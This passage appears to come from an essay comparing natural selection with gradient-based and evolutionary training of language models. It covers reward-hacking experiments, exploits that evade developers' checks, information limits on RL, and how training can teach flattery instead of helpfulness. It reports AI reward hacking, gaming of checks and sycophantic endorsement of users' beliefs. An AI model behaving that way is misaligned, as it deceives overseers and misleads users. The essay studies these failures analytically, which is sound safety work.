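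Despite these differences, the two methods reached similar accuracy on most of the tasks, but ES had more side effects on other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 3.7 percentage points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, its score rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that ES progressively weakened a model's earlier skills, and that the model's weights drifted about 1,000 times as far under ES as under GRPO.

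These results are some evidence that gradient descent can correct a fault with less damage elsewhere. But they concern only the loss of skills, and a method that disturbs more skills could still be less likely to find an exploit.

### Reward hacking with and without gradients

Qiu and colleagues compared reward hacking under the two methods by training Qwen2.5 7B to answer more concisely. The reward was

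R = −|length of the answer − length of the reference answer|

with length measured in characters. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer is "Red". The reward took no account of whether an answer was correct or even made sense, so any three characters would have scored as well as "Red". The training set had only two questions, one asking for 3 + 5 and the other whether penguins can fly. The test set had eight.

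Qiu and colleagues trained with GRPO at various strengths of the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, and measured drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answers. ES had no penalty at all. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 steps, and both methods produced 30 answers per question in each step. The most successful settings gave these averages, with the reward rescaled so that 1 is perfect:

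| Method | Strength of penalty | Reward | Drift | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| ES, less noise | No penalty | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| ES, more noise | No penalty | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

With little or no penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages leave out these models. A stronger penalty prevented this reward hacking, but models trained with ES avoided it with no penalty and earned about as much reward.

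Qiu and colleagues explain the result partly by what each method optimises. GRPO optimises the reward of a single set of weights, while ES optimises the average reward across random changes to the weights. An exploit that depends on a precise arrangement of weights will often fail under those changes, which lowers its average reward.

Suppose honest answers get a reward of 0.9 and small changes to the weights hardly affect them. An exploit gets 1 when it works and 0.2 when it fails. If the exploit still works after 60 per cent of the random changes, its average reward is 0.68, and ES favours honest answers. At 95 per cent, the average rises to 0.96, and ES favours the exploit. A general habit of flattery might well still work after small changes, so this explanation gives little reason to expect ES to prevent it.

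Their other explanation is that the two methods introduce randomness at different points. GRPO chooses each word, or part of a word, partly at random, so every choice is another chance to produce a meaningless symbol that earns a reward. ES makes its random changes to the weights before the answer begins. Qiu and colleagues also suggest this smooths out sudden jumps in the reward, but say this hypothesis still needs direct evidence.

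The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of precision. During training, the ES models always chose the most probable next word, so a rare symbol appeared only if a change to the weights made it the most probable choice. GRPO produced 60,000 answers per run, so if one in 1,000 had contained such a symbol, training would have had about 60 chances to reinforce it. The difference may come from which answers each method produced during training, as with the GPT-OSS models that learned to cheat only when the prompt mentioned the loopholes.

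Step size is another possible cause. At lower learning rates, GRPO changed the length of the answers very little, whatever the penalty. At the higher rate needed to improve the score, it hacked the reward. But with a slightly stronger penalty at that same rate, gradient descent reached a reward of 0.911 without hacking.

ES might also have found an exploit with more training. Even at its best average of 0.919, its answers still differed from the reference length by about 160 characters on average. The experiment used one model, two training questions and four runs per setting, so its results are suggestive but can't establish a general advantage.

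Hoy and colleagues conclude that ES doesn't always drift less than GRPO from the original model's answers. ES drifted less on their first task, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues, but when they trained on several tasks in turn, it usually caused more drift on the other tasks. Their work and the study of forgetting examine drift and lost skills, so neither overturns the finding about reward hacking.

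### When precision helps an exploit

Other kinds of search without gradients do exploit flaws in how results are scored. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs, uses a language model to rewrite them, and keeps the versions that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is a frequent problem. One user said that the system had created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. AlphaEvolve's developers had written instructions for an AI critic that looked for common loopholes before each search, but hacks still often appeared. AlphaEvolve is a poor guide to what selection alone would find, however, because its language model proposes clever changes, while biological mutation is blind.

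Using the reward more precisely doesn't remove the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games designed to reveal unsafe behaviour. The models settled on strategies that quickly earned reward before they had discovered the safe one. Refining credit assignment (working out more precisely which actions earned the reward), using larger models and changing the prompts all left this behaviour largely unchanged.

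Restricting gradient descent may work better. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the direction of the weight changes shifted much more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean ones. They then removed any part of an update outside a set of directions taken from a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the exploits and better preserved performance on the real task. Freedom to move in other directions seems to have helped the models find exploits. But this restriction is very different from the coarseness of evolution, because Deng and colleagues chose the permitted directions for being clean, while *G* reflects whatever variation a population happens to have.

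Precision becomes a disadvantage when developers' checks catch some forms of an exploit more often than others. Suppose again that an exploit earns 0.3 more than honest work and that getting caught subtracts 1. The checks catch version A half the time and version B a fifth of the time, so on average A earns 0.2 less than honest work and B earns 0.1 more. If the two versions are equally common and an optimiser can only raise or lower their frequency together, it will reduce both, because their combined average is 0.05 below honest work. An optimiser that can adjust them separately will remove A and make B more common.

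The advantage reverses if the checks catch B only 5 per cent of the time. B then earns 0.25 more than honest work, and the two versions average +0.025. The coarse optimiser now spreads both, while the precise one at least removes A. Greater precision removes what the checks penalise and strengthens what they miss, so its overall effect depends on the checks.

A coarse correction can also cover cases that nobody has tested. The *ADH1B* variant makes drinking unpleasant whether the alcohol comes from beer, wine or fermented rice. Training KataGo against the ring attack changed its play much more narrowly, and new versions of the attack still worked. Developers can broaden a precise correction by training on many versions of an exploit, but they have to find or generate those versions first.

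## How much information reaches each process

Gradient descent gives every weight its own correction, but those corrections can only reflect information in the training data and scores. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most important difference they know of between training and evolution. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that natural selection could gain only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent can gain far more from the same number of batches of text. They are right about text prediction, but the contrast is much smaller for reinforcement learning, where reward hacking mostly arises.

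A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one card among 32 takes five such questions, because each answer halves the possibilities, so the card's identity carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The more you expected something, the less information you get from learning it. If you gave it a probability of *p*, you get −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 when *p* is one half and about 0.014 when *p* is 99 per cent.

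### Limits on what selection can learn

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes Motoo Kimura as one of the first population geneticists to treat natural selection as a way of gaining information about the environment. In a 1961 paper, Kimura related this gain to the cost of selection, meaning how unequally members of a population reproduce.

Yudkowsky gives a simple version of this limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Suppose two parents have 16 children on average. For the population to stay the same size, all but two must die or fail to reproduce. Selection then keeps one child in eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The real gain would be smaller, since many children die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

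Robert Worden's 1995 paper, *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, reached a similar result for sexually reproducing species. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives his figure for mammals as around one bit per generation. For a single part of an organism, the limit depends on how strongly selection acts on that part and is typically a small fraction of a bit. Yudkowsky combined Worden's figure with a mutation rate of one in 100 million per DNA base to argue that selection could protect at most 100 million bases (25 megabytes) of the 750-megabyte genome from decay.

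David MacKay (2002) calculated a much higher rate for species that reproduce sexually. In his model a genome is a row of *G* switches, and an organism's fitness is the number of switches in the good position. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one good switch per generation. With sex, a child takes each switch at random from one parent or the other. Suppose that a fraction *f* of each parent's switches are good, in independent places. The child then has *fG* good switches on average, with a variance of ½*f*(1 − *f*)*G*. Mixing genes therefore creates variation without lowering the average, whereas most mutations do harm. If selection keeps the better half of the children, the average rises in each generation by about

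0.62 √(f(1 − f)G)

With 10,000 switches, half of them good, the gain is 31 switches per generation, and the population would reach perfection in about 250 generations.

MacKay's model assumes that each switch adds to fitness regardless of the others, and critics think this is too unrealistic for the result to apply to any living species. He also simulated switches that work in pairs. The sexual population was less fit than the asexual one at first, because mixing broke up good pairs. It eventually became fitter because it was better at removing harmful mutations.

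A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution from what they would be without it. If selection settles *n* DNA bases that could each have been any of four, it has added 2*n* bits. The gain per generation is at most

kNC

where *N* is the population size, *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and *C* is the cost of selection in bits. For example, if half a population has genes that lead to 20 per cent more offspring than average, and the other half has genes that lead to 20 per cent fewer, *C* is about 0.03.

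With that cost and a population of 10,000, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier adaptations.

Strong selection is an inefficient way to add information to a genome. The only way to guarantee that a new mutation spreads is to let only its carrier reproduce, which yields just one bit of information per bit of selection cost. Weak selection improves the odds for many useful variants at once and can yield up to *N* bits per bit of cost. In one simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 variable sites, it kept 88 bits in the genome at a cost of about 0.001 bits per generation. Kimura and Worden reached stricter limits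 because they treated evolution as deterministic, which excludes slight changes in the odds. The higher yield of weak selection also undermines the 25-megabyte figure, which relies on Worden's limit.

"A handful of bits per generation" is therefore too low as a limit, although it could be about right for what human ancestors gained. Whatever the total was, only part of it shaped appetite, because the same births and deaths also shaped immune systems, bones and everything else that affects reproduction.

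### Bits per token and bits per episode

In pretraining, every token of text supplies information. If a model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the next token carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000), when the model assigns equal probability to all of them. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this drops to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. For most of training it is about 3 bits, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

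An episode of RL is one complete attempt at a task. If the score is only pass or fail, and the model passes with probability *p*, the score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1 per cent or 99 per cent, the average is only 0.08 bits, because the result is seldom a surprise. The length of the episode makes no difference to this limit.

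An example in *bits per sample* shows how much the information from the two methods can differ on the same task. An untrained model has to complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent. Seeing the correct word gives it 16.6 bits. If it instead guesses a word and learns only whether the guess was right, it gets 0.00018 bits on average.

The table puts a thousand of each unit side by side.

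| Signal | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of text, upper limit | 17,000 |
| 1,000 tokens of text, for most of pretraining | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail episodes, half passed | 1,000 |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail episodes, 1 per cent passed | about 80 |
| 1,000 generations, at Worden's one bit each | 1,000 |
| 1,000 generations, at 600 bits each | 600,000 |

The table understates how much computation episodes take. If each episode is 10,000 tokens long, the model must produce ten million tokens over 1,000 episodes to receive at most 1,000 bits, whereas training on ten million tokens of text would supply about 30 million bits. Ord thinks training on very long tasks can require a million tokens per episode, which would widen the gap a hundredfold.

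Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* provides some experimental support. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. When the company used RL to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, training about 3 million added weights worked as well as retraining the whole model. In supervised training, where the model learns from example answers, small sets of added weights fell behind once the dataset was too large for them. The company had predicted this difference. Its RL run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt it could supply at most about 320,000 bits. But 3 million weights could have stored several million bits, so the result would probably have been the same at ten bits per attempt. It shows that RL needs little storage, but doesn't confirm the one-bit figure.

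The limit also depends on how developers design the score. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a reward for every token could carry information in proportion to the length of the episode. Ord accepts that partial credit could help, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

Reward models give finer scores, but the extra digits can be misleading. When a rater picks the better of two answers, the choice carries at most one bit of information. A reward model trained on 100,000 such choices can score millions of answers to several decimal places. Those scores contain no more information about what the raters want than the choices and the model's pretraining supplied, and the remaining detail comes from how the model extrapolates.

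### How the totals compare with evolution

A whole RL run can receive about as much information as evolution might have gained. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its scores carried at most 5.3 million bits. At 600 bits per generation, human evolution would gain 6 million bits in 10,000 generations, or nearly 300,000 years. At one bit per generation, it would gain only 10,000 bits. By these estimates, the RL run received between about the same amount and 530 times as much, and later runs may well be larger.

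Ord assumes that GPT-4's pretraining used about ten trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, those tokens would supply 30 trillion bits, more than five million times the maximum for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL.

These figures describe how much information is available, and a network may not absorb all of it. They also measure different things, since a bit in the evolutionary models describes the state of a population, while a bit in RL describes the result of one attempt. But the similarity between selection and pass-or-fail RL goes beyond the numbers, because both reduce a long series of actions, a lifetime or an episode, to a crude measure of success that doesn't show which actions were responsible.

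### Why a few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL can teach a network important things, exploits included, even though it supplies little information. RL often produces strong gains within ten updates. With 512 episodes per update, as in the DeepSeek run, ten updates could supply at most 5,120 bits.

The essay speculates that this is because RL's few bits all concern success at the task. Most of the information in text concerns other things, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers gives a signal at every token, yet according to the essay it works less well than RL on the same task. The essay adds that RL works only when pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour. Learning English from pass-or-fail scores, for example, would take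 far too many bits.

The essay's argument relies on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the reward perfectly captures what developers want. Without that assumption, the argument applies equally well to reward hacking. Suppose that a pretrained model uses a certain exploit in one attempt in 1,000, and that on a set of impossible tasks only the exploit passes. Identifying one behaviour in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At that pass rate each episode provides about 0.011 bits, so nearly 900 episodes would be enough, which is roughly the number needed to see the exploit succeed once. Actual training is less efficient than this minimum, but a run with millions of episodes still provides far more information than it needs.

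Ord suspects that RL has narrower effects than pretraining because it gives the model so little information. Pretraining improved models on thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, whereas RL improves them mainly on what developers choose to train. If he is right, a correction taught by RL might also apply mainly to cases like those in which the model learned it.

### Two targets with the same scores

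More data can help determine which of two targets a network learns only if some of the data fit one target better than the other. Helpfulness and approval, the two targets in the earlier two-weight example, each imply a score for every answer.

| Answer | Score for helping the user | Score for winning approval |
|---|---|---|
| A correct repair to a faulty program | 1 | 1 |
| A clear explanation of a tax form | 1 | 1 |
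| A cake recipe that leaves out the flour | 0 | 0 |
| A rude reply that ignores the question | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are identical, so these examples can't show which target the developers meant. An ideal learner that initially considered the two targets equally likely would still do so after four billion such examples. Each score might carry up to one bit of information about whether an answer passes, but it carries none about which target is right.

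One further example would separate them:

| Answer | Score for helping the user | Score for winning approval |
|---|---|---|
| Warm praise for a business plan that will fail | 0 | 1 |

If the developers score this answer correctly, the ideal learner gains exactly one bit, which is enough to identify the target. The learner can also tolerate some scoring mistakes. If raters get such cases wrong a fifth of the time and the learner allows for it, each score shifts the odds by a factor of four, up or down. After ten cases, eight of them scored correctly, the odds would be 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1, in favour of helpfulness. But if most raters like the praise, as users liked GPT-4o's flattery, these examples teach the network to seek approval, and adding more of them makes the problem worse.

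A larger dataset is more likely to contain any examples that separate the targets. If one example in 10,000 does so, a set of 1,000 probably contains none, while a set of a million contains about 100.

When the scores fit two targets equally well, the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily or tries more often. *bits per sample* suggests that RL may favour crude shortcuts for this reason. A model often tries matching a type of problem to a familiar line of thought, and when that passes, training makes it more common. The model hardly ever tries a more general strategy, so training rarely reinforces one. This is a conjecture about why models that excel in programming competitions still leave obvious bugs in large programs. The RoBERTa experiment that Pope cites found the opposite tendency, because with enough pretraining the model used the general rule instead of the superficial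 cue. Both cases concern skills, and a network might not learn one goal over another in the same way.

The AI flattery that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't settle the question. Where raters reward flattery, aiming for approval fits their scores better than aiming to be helpful does.

### Whether the network already has the right concept

Pope notes that a network, unlike ancestral humans, can already have a concept of its intended target. Bred animals differ from networks in the same way. A dog's genome contains no concept of what people want in a companion, even though breeders selected for it, whereas a current language model can list the qualities of a good dog on request. Some developers also write long descriptions of the values they want a model to have and train the model on those descriptions. Genes may well encode a few fairly abstract concepts,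 though, perhaps including that of a snake.

RL has to supply much less information if the pretrained network already has the concept of helpfulness. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network has a million concepts that could each serve as a goal, all equally easy to adopt. Picking out one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, which even a short RL run could supply. Building the concept from pass-or-fail scores would take far more. But approval is also one of the million concepts, and scores that fit both approval and helpfulness can supply 19 of the 20 bits without supplying the last one, which decides between the two.

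The usual reply is that representing a goal does not mean pursuing it. A pretrained model can write in the voice of a kind character or a cruel one, and it could still do so after memorising a description of the values its developers want. Similarly, people who understand inclusive fitness rarely make it their aim. Knowledge does have some influence, though. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that what people know about nutrition sometimes changes what they eat despite their cravings. The human case is also an imperfect guide, because our drives evolved long before we had the concept of fitness, while pretraining gives a network its concepts before RL shapes its behaviour.

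Training can also connect a concept to behaviour. Developers have trained models to recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to question it gently. A user who wants agreement may dislike that reply, as in the business plan example. When such training fails, the model most often endorses the user's delusion. Another part of its training encourages this failure by rewarding the model for pleasing users.

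Even with the business plan included, if the developers' graders scored all five answers correctly, the network could have learned to win the graders' approval instead of to be helpful. To separate the two targets, developers need answers that fool the graders, but graders score those answers wrongly. Developers can get around this by planting a fault themselves, for instance by hiding a bug in a program and rewarding only answers that report it, regardless of what a grader would have thought. Because a language model represents both helpfulness and approval, developers can also have it write and score cases in which the two conflict, though someone still has to check the scores.
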